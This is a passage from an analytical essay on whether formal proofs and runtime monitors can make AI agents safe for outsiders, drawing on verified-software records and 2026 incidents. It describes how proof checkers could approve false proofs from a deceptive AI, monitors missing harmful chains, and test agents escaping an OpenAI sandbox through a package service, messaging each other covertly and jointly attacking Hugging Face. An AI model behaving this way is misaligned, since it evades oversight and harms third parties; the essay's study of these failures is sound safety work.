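Suppose the engineers choose the cautious interpretation. They suspect that there is a ford but know nothing about its flood threshold F, the largest daily release that leaves it dry. To be provably safe, a release r must satisfy r ≤ F for every value of F that the model allows. If F could be anything from 0 upwards, the only provably safe release is 0. But at least 3 units flow in each day, so with no releases even a reservoir that starts at 20 passes 80 by the 21st day, and no policy can meet both requirements.

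If the engineers instead assume that F is at least 6, they can again prove that their earlier fix, which never releases more than 6 units, keeps both the reservoir and the ford safe. The village can rely on this proof only if the assumption is true, which somebody has to check in the valley with a measuring pole.

Partial knowledge of F is of limited help. If the engineers know only that F is at least f, the controller can release at most f units a day. In a long wet spell with an inflow of 6 units a day, the level then rises by at least 6 − f each day. The table shows how long a reservoir that starts at 20 can last.

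| Known lower limit on the threshold, f | Day on which the level passes 80 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11 |
| 3 | 21 |
| 5 | 61 |
| 5.9 | 601 |
| 6 | Never |

A guarantee for 60 days is still worth having, especially if the engineers use the time to go and look at the ford.

The same tradeoff arises with any outsider. Let Θ be the set of all the outsiders that a model allows for, and let Safe(θ) be the set of policies that don't harm a particular outsider θ. The policies that are provably safe for everybody are those in

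Safe(Θ) = ⋂ Safe(θ), taken over every θ in Θ

Adding possibilities to Θ can only remove policies from this set. If Θ is too small, it may omit the people who actually live downstream, but if it contains every conceivable outsider, there may be no policies left. Even releasing no water may not qualify, since Θ could include a mill that needs at least 1 unit a day, and any release might flood the ford.

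The engineers could give a probabilistic guarantee instead of a certain one. If they survey 300 randomly chosen fords in similar valleys and none floods at a release of 6, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such fords do. They could then give a numerical guarantee to a village they had never visited, and Ammann insists that guarantees need not mean 100%. Dickson objects that a 1% chance of failure is far too high for the gravest threats, because an adversary will look for the cases that fail. That objection is weaker for an accidental flood than for a biological weapon. But a survey can cover only the kinds of harm the engineers have already thought of, such as flooded fords.

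Proofs can still be useful, since most engineering relies on assumptions that fall between these two extremes, neither empty nor certain. But the dilemma does mean that no proof can establish safety for outsiders about whom nobody has assumed anything. Researchers have proposed several ways to supply the missing assumptions, which differ in who has to know what.

### Lists and caps

The experts who compile an approved list have to know that each entry is harmless to everyone it might affect. Outsiders don't have to do anything, but they rely on the experts to have thought of them. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) give the example of a program that Alice and Bob both consider safe because neither sees any effect on themselves, even though it harms Eve.

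Lists work best when their entries are specific. A DNA sequence is always the same sequence, but "send an email" covers both a birthday greeting and a threat. Moon and Varshney warn that if a list includes a tool that can run any command, an agent can pass that tool a dangerous program without leaving the list. Franco and Gershenson also give a formal version of this warning.

A cap limits how much the system does rather than what it does. As with the dam's gate, designers can choose a cap that protects people only if they know how much the weakest recipient can withstand. If they don't, they can at least make the cap as low as the task allows. The verifier in the earlier example accepted any release between x − 74 and x − 17. Suppose the controller must always choose the smallest release in that range, or 0 if the lower limit is negative. It releases nothing until the level passes 74, then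 releases x − 74 units, which is never more than 6. The ford stays dry although nobody knew it was there. No other rule could guarantee the village a lower maximum, because a long wet spell eventually forces the controller to release 6 units in a day.

Removing the AI system's freedom to choose also prevents it from using that freedom against somebody the specification left out. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that a solution is the only correct one, though the purpose there is to stop an AI system from hiding messages in its choice of answer.

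But minimizing one effect can easily make another worse. If the reservoir starts at 20 and the inflow is 3, the new rule releases no water for 19 days, which is good for the ford but terrible for the fish. The designers still have to know what is downstream to tell whether small releases do less harm than large ones.

### Contracts with outside parties

The villagers know the ford best, so perhaps they should supply the assumption. They could promise that the ford will stay dry as long as the release never exceeds 6, and the operators could prove that it never does. Together, the promise and the proof imply a dry ford, without the operators having to model the village or the villagers having to understand the controller.

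Tegmark and Omohundro propose provable contracts, which could enforce such an agreement. They also suggest "provable meta-contracts", which limit how people may create or change other contracts. A meta-contract could specify a voting procedure for updates, for example, or require every contract to obey local law. It could also forbid the operators from raising the limit without the village's consent.

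Contracts have a big advantage over lists and caps drawn up by designers, because each party describes only what it knows best. If the villagers build a lower footbridge, they are responsible for reporting it. But they can do so only if they know that the dam exists, know their own limits and can state them in the contract's terms. The owner of a small server may not know how many requests it can handle until it crashes. Outsiders may also have reasons to misstate their limits. A village that falsely claims to flood at 2 units gets a wider safety margin, and perhaps compensation, but the operators can no longer control the reservoir. And if a second dam opens on a tributary, each controller may keep its promise to release no more than 6 units while 12 units reach the ford. Somebody then has to divide the village's limit between the two dams.

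The hardest cases are parties that have signed no contract. Forbidding any effect on them by default would stop almost all useful activity, while permitting every effect would leave them unprotected. This is the same dilemma as before, but for fewer people. A river can't sign a contract, so a regulator or a neighbor would have to sign for it.

### Boundaries around other agents

One proposal would protect outsiders without requiring knowledge of what they want or can withstand. Living things have boundaries, such as a cell's membrane or a person's skin, and much of what we call harm involves breaking through one. If researchers could define these boundaries mathematically, a specification could require an AI system to leave them intact.

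Andrew Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, defines them by how influence travels. He divides the world into a living system's interior V, its environment E, and a boundary with two parts. Influence flows inwards through the passive part P and outwards through the active part A. For a villager, P includes eyes and ears, while A includes hands and voice. The boundary is roughly what statisticians call a Markov blanket, a set of variables that screens off one part of a system from the rest. Critch measures how badly the environment breaks through it at time t by

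I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)

Here I is conditional mutual information, the number of bits we learn about the system's next state by looking at the environment when we already know the present state of the system and its boundary. Critch calls this infiltration. If it is zero, everything that reached the interior came in through P.

Suppose a house in the village has a cellar that counts as part of its interior. Each day the water table is high with probability ½, regardless of what happened before. The cellar is wet the next day if the water table was high and dry if it wasn't, and nobody in the house can observe the water table. Knowing today's water table would turn a 50/50 guess about tomorrow's cellar into a certainty, so the infiltration is 1 bit a day. The measure detects the damp without any information about how much the owners value a dry cellar, which a definition of harm based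 on utilities would need.

But the modelers still have to include the cellar and the water table, because the infiltration is zero without them. It is also zero if the controller keeps the water table high all the time, since the cellar is then always wet and there is nothing left to learn, so a permanent flood would score better than an occasional one. Researchers could fix this by defining infiltration in terms of interventions, so that it measures how the cellar would respond if somebody changed the water table.

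Dalrymple hopes to use boundaries in safety specifications. *boundaries for formalizing an mvp morality* (MVP stands for "minimum viable product") collects his statements on the subject, including what he calls the deontic sufficiency hypothesis. It says that there is some set of human-understandable features that AI can feasibly keep near zero, and that doing so would make humanity's survival very likely. He thinks many of these features could be boundary violations. The approach would cover deaths from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, which develops inside the boundary. A critic quoted in *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* doubts that any finite set of rules could ensure humanity's survival. *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* supports the approach but claims only that it captures a good part of safety.

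In a written exchange titled *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Dalrymple (nicknamed davidad) agrees that clean air and clean water would need separate specifications. The village's ford has the same problem, because it belongs to the river and lies outside every villager's skin. He also notes that an overzealous protector of boundaries would stop a surgeon from cutting into a patient to remove a tumor. The specification therefore has to allow for consent, which he doesn't yet know how to express mathematically. A commenter asks how much of a toxin somebody may put in another person's food before it counts as a violation, given that we all breathe carbon dioxide on one another. The flood threshold raises the same question. The commenter suggests that AI systems could respect boundaries the law already protects, such as property and municipal borders, but these differ from place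 to place, and somebody would have to enter them in the model.

With boundaries, modelers must still locate each outsider and decide where it begins and ends, but they don't have to find out its preferences. Even a correctly located boundary may not protect software. A public server receives requests through an interface that its owner built for the purpose, which makes the interface part of P. If an agent crashes the server with too many requests, all of the agent's influence arrives through P, so the infiltration is zero.

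## How the assumptions behind real proofs have fared

Advocates and sceptics agree that every proof rests on assumptions but disagree about how often those assumptions fail. The best evidence comes from verified software, because other people have had years to look for faults in it.

### A verified compiler

A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor, and a faulty one can silently make a correct program incorrect. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, spent three years looking for such faults with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. Each program prints one number calculated from its final state. The researchers compiled the same program with several compilers and compared the numbers. Csmith avoids code whose meaning the C standard leaves open, so if the numbers differed, at least one compiler was faulty.

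Researchers reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One of the 11 was CompCert, whose developer had proved that the code it produces behaves as the source program requires.

Six of CompCert's bugs were in its front end, which reads the C program and which the proof did not model. In one case, the front end mishandled a comparison with −1, so the compiled program returned 0 instead of 1. Two more bugs came from the proof's model of the PowerPC processor. One PowerPC instruction has room only for numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. The model left out this property of the processor, and CompCert produced an instruction containing −44,432, which the next tool in the chain rejected.

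Csmith mainly tests a compiler's middle stages, which rewrite programs to make them faster. It found bugs in those stages in every other compiler tested, but none in CompCert, whose proof covered them. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong translations, after about six years of processor time. Csmith's bug reports had also helped persuade CompCert's main developer to extend the proof to more of the front end.

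CompCert's theorem applies only when the compiler produces code, so a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it too. A comment on *Trust, But Verify*, a blog post by Csmith co-creator Regehr, describes later tests in which newer versions of CompCert stopped with an internal error. Such failures are a nuisance for programmers but much safer than a wrong translation.

### Three verified distributed systems

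A distributed system is a group of computers that work together, often keeping copies of the same data so the service survives if one fails. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three verified research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16 bugs by reading the code, testing it on networks and disks that misbehaved in realistic ways, and checking whether bugs in one system also occurred in the others.

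| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the verified program to the network, disk and operating system | 11 | A server could lose data in a crash because it deleted its old backup before saving the new one |
| Specifications | 2 | A check in a sample program was always true, so it checked nothing |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reported that a program had passed when the prover had in fact crashed |

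Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code could make a server crash or hang. The parts of each system that contained the bugs typically had a few hundred lines of code, out of tens of thousands.

Several bugs involved properties that the proofs assumed or left out. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its developers used a type of connection that can lose or duplicate messages. In Verdi, a server could run out of memory if another server fell more than 500,000 requests behind. The function that failed came from verified code, but the proof did not cover memory use.

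Chapar's proof also missed a way the system could fail. When a message was too large to send, a software library could keep the first part and attach it to the next message. One failed request could therefore corrupt data that other users read.

The IronFleet program carried out each request only once, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. A bank using the altered program could make the same transfer twice. IronFleet's developers already knew about the gap and did not consider it a bug, because their definition of correctness didn't include the requirement.

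Fonseca and colleagues then built a tool that finds such gaps by disabling parts of a program and checking whether the proof still succeeds. If the reservoir's controller had a limit of 6 units that its specification didn't mention, the tool could show that the proof still succeeds without the limit, and somebody might ask what the limit was for. But the tool can only draw attention to precautions that the program already takes, and the first reservoir controller had no such limit.

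The same study contains some of the best evidence for verification. Over more than eight months, the researchers looked for mistakes in the three verified prototypes' protocols, the notoriously difficult rules by which the computers coordinate, and found none. Users and developers of four mature unverified systems had reported 12 protocol bugs in one year. Fonseca and colleagues caution against comparing total bug counts, because the unverified systems have many more features and users. Three prototypes are also a small sample.

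They attribute the result to redundancy. A verified component can violate its intended property only if developers make a mistake in the program and a matching mistake in the specification or the verifier. This redundancy protects well against slips, which rarely match by chance, but poorly against ignorance, because one missing fact can cause both mistakes. For example, the engineers who had never heard of the village neither limited the release nor specified a limit.

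### Wi-Fi keys and processor timing

The WPA2 protocol encrypts Wi-Fi traffic. A device and a router first agree on an encryption key by exchanging four messages, known as a handshake. *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) gave a proof for this family of protocols. In 2017, two researchers found that a device might reinstall a key it was already using, which could expose the data the key was supposed to protect.

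The verification company Galois argued in *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability* that the vulnerability did not invalidate the earlier proofs, because they concerned the secrecy of the key and the identities of the two parties and had never covered the behavior in question. The model included the key but omitted one of its properties, the number of times a device installed it. Galois regards such omissions as intentional, since each proof addresses one part of a larger security problem. It also admits that researchers are tempted to advertise their results with statements such as "we have proved this protocol secure", which leave out the limits of the theorem.

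The first repairs rested only on informal arguments, and in 2018 the same two researchers found ways around them. In *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11’s WPA2*, Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020) then built the first model detailed enough to reveal the 2017 flaw. They proved that certain later repairs prevent it, along with a much larger class of attacks. They had to model features that might seem irrelevant to security, including a power-saving sleep mode. The proof made the repairs far more trustworthy, but it came only after someone had discovered what the model needed to include.

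Processor side channels are physical effects, such as small differences in timing, that reveal information a program is supposed to keep secret. The Spectre and Meltdown flaws, made public in January 2018, showed that such effects could let programs learn data they had no permission to read. Hardware models in earlier proofs, including the one behind seL4's confidentiality theorem, typically described the result of each instruction but not how long it took, so they omitted one way that information can pass between programs.

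### A helicopter under attack

The strongest practical evidence for verification comes from HACMS, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. It tested whether proofs could protect vehicles from remote hacking. Professional hackers first spent six weeks attacking the original vehicles, with full access to their source code and documentation (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017, *The HACMS program*). They found serious weaknesses in every vehicle, and in one test they took control of a small quadcopter in flight.

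Researchers then rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code, according to DARPA's *HACMS*. They proved that the new software was free of a large class of memory errors and that it would ignore any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials. They also proved that the motor controller would eventually act on every valid message that reached the quadcopter. The proof doesn't cover messages that don't arrive, so an attacker could still jam the radio. The hackers had another six weeks and failed to break in.

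For the next, harder test, the researchers added an unverified camera program, used seL4 to isolate it from the flight software, and gave the hackers full control of it. During a flight, the hackers disabled the camera program but could not affect anything the quadcopter needed to fly. The team applied the same methods to Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. DARPA repeated the attack while the helicopter was in the air with two test pilots on board. The hackers again failed to get out of the isolated part of the software, and the pilots noticed no difference in how the helicopter flew.

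This is impressive because the attackers were skilled, had the source code and had already broken into the earlier versions. However, the tests excluded physical access, the programme assumed the hardware was correct, and both accounts come at least partly from DARPA itself. Within those limits, the assumptions behind the proofs withstood a serious attempt to break them.

HACMS also produced a guarantee that could protect outsiders. In the last phase, the researchers added verified software that keeps the helicopter inside a set area, even if malware has infected other components. As long as the helicopter's position readings are accurate, this protects everybody outside the area, and nobody has to list them or find out what they value. It doesn't protect people on the ground inside the area.

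### AI as prover and bug finder

Proofs of this kind used to require enormous effort. Fisher and colleagues report about 480,000 lines of proof for the roughly 10,000 lines of C in seL4. AI has made verification much cheaper. In one recent project, ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved it correct in Lean without human help. One of the main theorems states that for any data d smaller than a gigabyte,

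decompress(compress(d)) = d

Kiran Gopinathan tested the result in April 2026 and describes the test in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me). He removed the theorems and documentation so that nothing showed the code was verified, then asked the AI model Claude to look for faults. In about 19 hours, Claude ran more than 105 million tests and found no memory faults in the verified code.

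It did find two faults, both in code that the agents had not verified. The part of lean-zip that reads archive files could crash because it relied on the content size stated in the archive without checking it. The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs to run, and could cause a program to write outside its allotted memory. The clean result for the rest is encouraging, although it is partly due to Lean itself, which rules out many memory errors. The theorem above also covers only files that the compressor produced, so it does not apply to files that attackers write themselves.

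Proofs can also catch bugs that AI reviewers miss. Category Labs, which is verifying high-risk parts of the Monad blockchain, reports that the work uncovered bugs Claude Opus 4.8 had overlooked.

Recent faults in the proof checker are more troubling for the gatekeeper proposal. Tegmark and Omohundro argued that an AI system's motives don't matter because it cannot prove a false theorem, but this assumes that the checker has no exploitable faults. In July 2026 Lean's developers fixed two bugs in its kernel, the core component that checks proofs. Either bug could allow a malicious program to get any statement approved, including a false one.

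Patrick Hulin found the first bug with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean (2026) played down the danger in its release notes, because a program able to exploit the bug already had cruder ways to cheat, and the recommended method for checking untrusted proofs was unaffected. The second bug was more serious because it could defeat that method too. It came to light after Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. The disproof was invalid, but Lean accepted it. Tildes' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the developers as saying they issued a fix an hour after receiving the report.

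The independent checker nanoda didn't have the second bug but had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single false proof could exploit both, according to Lean. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a fault outside the kernel, in a function that handles text. The fault, which the company found while using GPT-5.6 to review code, made Lean display a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as correct.

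These faults cast little doubt on ordinary verified software, since an honest developer is very unlikely to stumble on a proof that exploits them. But a gatekeeper checks proofs from an AI system that may be trying to deceive it, so it must withstand deliberate exploitation. Running several independent checkers makes deception harder, because a false proof then has to exploit a fault in each one.

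### From known interfaces to the open internet

This record supports the advocates' claim that proofs are reliable within their models. Apart from the kernel bugs, most failures came from unverified code, incomplete specifications and wrong assumptions about networks or hardware. For software with known interfaces, engineers can test for these problems directly. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing toolkit that detects 13 of the 16 bugs they had found, partly by simulating everything a network or disk may legitimately do, such as losing a message or saving only half a file.

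An AI agent on the internet interacts with far more outside systems than a typical verified program does. Suppose each assumption about an outside system has a 99% chance of being true. If a program's proof relies on ten such assumptions, 0.1 of them will be false on average, so its developers can reasonably hope that all ten hold. If an agent deals with 1,000 servers and its proof relies on one assumption about each, ten will be false on average. The agent's developers also can't safely test these assumptions, because finding out how much traffic another firm's server can withstand might crash it.

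Mistakes are also harder to discover. When a compiler mistranslates a program, the person affected is usually a programmer who knows which compiler to blame and where to report the bug. The owner of a crashed server may not know that an agent caused the crash, let alone whose agent it was. Even with Wi-Fi, which had a published standard and many experts studying it, it took 12 years after the proof for anyone to discover what the proof's model had left out.

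## Whether harmless steps add up to a harmless whole

The second disagreement between sceptics and advocates is over whether checking actions one at a time can ever be enough. An AI agent takes many actions in a row while other agents act on the same world, so the combined effect may be harmful even if a verifier applies its rules correctly to every action.

Two reservoirs might sit on separate branches of one river, each with its own controller, proven never to release more than 6 units a day. Another ford lies below the point where the branches meet, and it floods when 8 or more units reach it in a day. If each controller releases 4 units one morning, the ford floods, even though both proofs are correct and both controllers stay well within their limits.

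This ford stays dry only if the two releases satisfy r₁ + r₂ < 8. Neither verifier can check that, because each has only one of the numbers. The operators could limit each dam to less than 4 units, but that would also forbid harmless combinations such as 5 and 2. Or they could put both dams and the ford into one model and check the sum, which is no harder than checking a single limit.

### Rules about steps and properties of traces

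Effects can also build up over time at a single dam. Say the first dam has one outlet near the surface and another at the bottom. The fish downstream can stand a day of cold water from the bottom outlet, but they die if it releases more than 30 units in any seven days. A rule that limits the bottom outlet to 6 units a day allows 42 units a week.

The daily limit is a rule about steps, which a verifier can apply to each release without knowing about any other day. The weekly limit is a property of traces. With bₜ for the bottom release on day t, it requires

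bₜ + bₜ₋₁ + … + bₜ₋₆ ≤ 30

on every day. The controller can still enforce it one step at a time if it stores the last six releases. The verifier adds them to the proposed release and rejects anything that takes the total past 30. This is a rule about steps again, but now the state includes the history that matters to the fish.

The original proof about the water level worked for the same reason, since the level already sums up all past inflows and releases. So checking one action at a time can be enough if the state records everything in the past that the harm depends on. Recording more of the past makes the model larger. If bottom releases come in whole units from 0 to 6, storing six of them multiplies the number of states by 7⁶, or 117,649.

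### Connecting two secure systems

Such bookkeeping isn't enough for noninterference, the property that one party's actions make no difference to what another party observes, because noninterference isn't a property of single traces. *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) argues this by comparing two systems. The first can produce every possible trace, so Bob learns nothing from it about Alice's commands, since anything he sees is compatible with anything she may have done. The second keeps only the traces in which the system shows Bob a copy of her commands. All of its traces were possible in the first system, yet it reveals all her commands to Bob, so a list of acceptable traces can't define noninterference.

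Daryl McCullough extended noninterference to systems whose behavior is partly left open. Roughly, his generalized noninterference requires everything Bob might send and see to be compatible with every sequence of commands from Alice. In *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, McCullough (1988) found that connecting two systems that each have this property can produce a system that lacks it.

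*Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), which McCullough co-wrote, gives an example for a closely related property. System A receives secret messages and also sends some, at moments outsiders can't predict. At some point it publicly announces that it has stopped, then announces whether the total number of secret messages sent and received was odd or even. An outsider learns nothing from this about the incoming messages, because A could always have changed the answer by sending one more. System B works the same way, except that it stops when it receives a signal.

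Suppose the two systems are connected, so that each sends its secret messages to the other and A's announcement is the signal that stops B. Both systems count every message that passes between them, so those messages no longer disguise anything. A and B must give the same answer if no secret message has come from anywhere else, so if one announces "odd" and the other "even", an outsider knows that at least one came from outside the pair.

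B's weakness is that a secret message just before the stop signal changes its answer. McCullough's stronger property, restrictiveness, rules this out by requiring a public input to have the same public consequences whether or not a secret input came immediately before it. McCullough (1990) showed in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* that connecting restrictive systems produces a restrictive system.

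The problem is feedback, where each system's output affects the other. McLean showed that generalized noninterference still holds if the first system only passes its output to the second. In *The composability of non-interference*, Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference is preserved when systems are connected without feedback, and found a way to connect systems with feedback that also preserves it.

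Two sandboxes that have each been proved safe may thus leak once their agents can exchange messages, unless their developers have proved a stronger property. McCullough's theorem addresses this problem well in an aircraft or a data center. It requires a proof for every connected component, or strict limits on what the unproved ones may send and receive. An agent on the internet exchanges messages with systems whose owners have proved nothing and accepted no such limits.

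### Permitted requests with harmful results

Permitted steps can also do damage inside a single computer. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a lightly altered true story from Tymshare, which sold time on its computers. A compiler there had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept statistics. Customers could name a file to receive optional debugging output, and one of them named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let the debugging output replace the billing records.

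Hardy points out that the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when somebody gave the compiler permission to write in that directory. The compiler then had authority from both the company and the customer, with no way to indicate which it was using for which file. His remedy is a capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants access to it. A customer would have to supply a capability for the output file, and no customer would have one for the billing file. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk later gave what they describe as the first formal definition of freedom from this kind of attack, so engineers can try to prove that a system has this property.

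An AI agent that reads a stranger's email while holding its user's passwords is in much the same position as the compiler. This is partly why CaMeL and FIDES record where each piece of data came from.

Dullien, in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (2017), explains how a program can do computations that nobody intended. A programmer imagines a machine with a certain set of states and writes a program that imitates it on a real computer, which has many more states. A bug or a hardware fault may put the computer into a "weird state", which corresponds to nothing in the intended machine. The program keeps applying its usual steps to this state. Each further input, even of a kind the program always accepts, now works like an instruction to a new machine that nobody designed, and whoever chooses the inputs can program it.

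A proof about the intended machine does not cover weird states, because its model has none. But Dullien also shows that a proof can cover them if the model includes them. He compares two versions of a small program that stores secrets behind passwords, and supposes that an attacker can change any single bit in its main memory. The attacker can make the version that keeps its data in linked lists reveal a secret. For the version with a plain table, Dullien proves that the attacker gains no significant advantage over guessing the password.

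*STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) found that a user could usually lead language-model agents through individually acceptable tool calls to a harmful result. The study tested safeguards in the agents' instructions, not formal proofs, so its result is not evidence about what a verifier would have missed.

### The level of detail at which a step looks harmless

Whether a step looks harmless depends on how much detail the checker's model includes. Releasing 4 units is harmless in a model of one dam, but in a model of the whole valley it may supply half the water in a flood. Writing to the billing file was permitted in a model of what the compiler could do, but it would have broken a rule in a model that also recorded on whose behalf the compiler was acting.

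How much these chains count against formal proof therefore depends on whether their combined effect falls on something in the model. If it does, a proof over whole traces can catch it. For example, a verifier that models both dams and the ford would reject releases of 4 and 4. But a longer trace doesn't help when the effect falls on something unmodeled.

To see why, write τ(h) for the trace that a model assigns to a real history h. Let h₁ be a year in which the two dams repeatedly flood the ford, and let h₂ be a year with the same inflows and releases in a valley where the ford is higher and stays dry. If the model leaves out the ford, then

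τ(h₁) = τ(h₂)

The verifier therefore has to accept both years or reject both, and the same would be true of a century of releases. Similarly, a boundary policy has to treat a large server and a small one alike.

Something similar happens when a monitor has the right rule but the record lacks the facts it needs. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, replayed recorded runs of AI agents through a monitor that checks whole traces. They wrote five general rules, each of which requires an approval before some risky kind of action. The rule for deletions and other irreversible actions is

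□ ∀a (destructive(a) → ⧫ approved(a))

where □ means "at every moment", ∀a means "for every a", and ⧫ means "at some earlier moment". The table shows how often at least one rule was broken, according to the monitor.

| Recorded runs | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Harmful chains from STAC | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |
| Successful attacks in AgentDojo | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| Harmless runs in AgentDojo | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |

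The misses and false alarms came from gaps in the records, not from the monitoring software. Three monitors, one of them with a formally verified core, flagged the same 347 chains. The records rarely included approvals and never included times. Without approvals, a rule about history can only check types of action, and a list of keywords would have given the same verdicts. In banking tasks, where honest users also move money, the rules caught 97.4% of successful attacks but flagged 79.2% of harmless runs.

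Kekatos and colleagues got better results with more specific rules when the records had more context, such as the source of a payee's details. This supports the advocates' view that whole-trace checking works when the trace contains the relevant facts. But even a complete record of approvals may not be enough to protect an outsider, because the person who approved an action may know no more about the outsider than the agent does.

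### Proofs over whole traces and their cost

Advocates of verification can reply that their proposals judge actions together rather than in isolation. Dalrymple and colleagues' specification scores a whole policy against a world model, and Lamport's standard of correctness covers every complete execution. Some newer tools apply the same idea to AI agents while they run. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes Agent-C, which checks whether the trace so far plus the proposed tool call would still meet the specification. ContrAgent, from *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), checks traces against contracts that state what each side assumes and guarantees.

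Contracts of this kind can also divide a proof among several systems. The operators of one dam could guarantee to release at most 3 units and those of the other at most 4, so that no more than 7 reach the ford, though neither reservoir could keep to its limit forever in a long wet spell. McLean describes a general principle, due to Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport, for using the components' specifications to determine whether the whole system meets its own specification. The principle applies to properties of traces, so it doesn't directly cover noninterference.

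Verifiers can search for dangerous combinations too. In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) represents an agent's abilities as points in a diagram, with arrows from sets of abilities to whatever they jointly make possible. In the simplest dangerous case, one agent has ability u₁, another has u₂, and only the two together lead to a forbidden result f. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have known about such combinations for decades. Spera's contribution is a quick way to compute everything a given set of abilities can lead to, in time roughly proportional to the size of the diagram.

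Such combinations are common. In a sample of 900 recorded agent runs, Spera found that 42.6% included a step that depended jointly on several earlier ones. But the method can find a dangerous combination only if somebody has drawn the arrow that represents it. An agent with 100 tools has 4,950 possible pairs of tools and 161,700 possible triples, and whether one of them is dangerous may depend on the external system the tools act on.

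Approving agents individually can miss dangers that arise when they work together. Franco and Gershenson imagine numbered senders and receivers. Each sender transmits its own number, and each receiver runs a dangerous program only if it receives its own number. Every agent is safe alone. Sender 1 is also safe with receiver 2, and sender 2 with receiver 1, so a list of approved agents that allowed every safe pair would have to include all four. That list would also allow sender 1 to work with receiver 1, which is dangerous. Leaving all the receivers off the list would prevent this, but it would also forbid many harmless pairs.

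Checking the whole system instead can take a huge amount of computation. An agent with limited memory must eventually stop or repeat itself, so a verifier can run it until it does. If the memory holds four numbers from 0 to 9, Franco and Gershenson's formula gives a maximum of 12⁴ steps, or 20,736. For three such agents that exchange messages, the maximum is 20,736³, or about 9 trillion. Reading the agents' code doesn't remove the difficulty, because the problem is PSPACE-complete and computer scientists expect no method to solve such problems quickly in every case.

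That is the worst case, and engineers can often avoid it by finding an invariant, as with the first reservoir. If they plan for a proof from the start, they can choose designs with simple invariants. An invariant is much harder to find for an agent that writes and runs its own programs.

Enforcement also makes agents less useful. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and found that runtime monitors' guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches of an agent's work. In one study, monitoring blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues caution that nobody has yet replicated this result.

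Even with unlimited computing power, a verifier may lack the data it needs. Franco and Gershenson distinguish what a monitor can compute from what it can observe, and note that cooperating agents may belong to different parties, each with its own safeguards. Messages between agents played a part in at least one of the 2026 incidents. If rival companies own the two dams, neither company's verifier can add r₁ and r₂ until somebody makes the companies share their figures, and that person has to know about the ford.

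## What the AI incidents of 2026 show

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that AI agents had acted against real organizations during tests of their hacking skills. The testers meant the agents to attack only practice targets. They relied on assumptions about what the agents could reach and what they would do there, and a formal safety proof would have needed many of the same assumptions. No such proof covered these tests, so the incidents can't refute one, but the testers' reports show which assumptions were false.

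### A package service with a second way out

OpenAI's incident arose from ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a given software flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, to show that it succeeded. Each agent worked in a sandbox with no direct internet access. To let the agents install software, OpenAI allowed them to request packages, or bundles of ready-made code, from a service on its own network that could fetch them from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company also ran the agents with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to measure what the agents could do.

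This isolation depended on the agents using the service only to install packages, but they found two other uses for it. They exploited previously unknown flaws to make the service send other requests for them, which gave them access to the internet. They also used it to leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant them to work alone. Leaving messages didn't require breaking into anything. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that an agent could do it with only the permissions needed to install packages, on a service that doesn't keep its users' activity apart.

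Lampson described channels like this in 1973. The agents discovered one another because the service's stored files showed which packages other users had fetched, much as Bob could tell from the free disk space that Alice had saved a file. Within days, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents did things together that they could not have done alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest.

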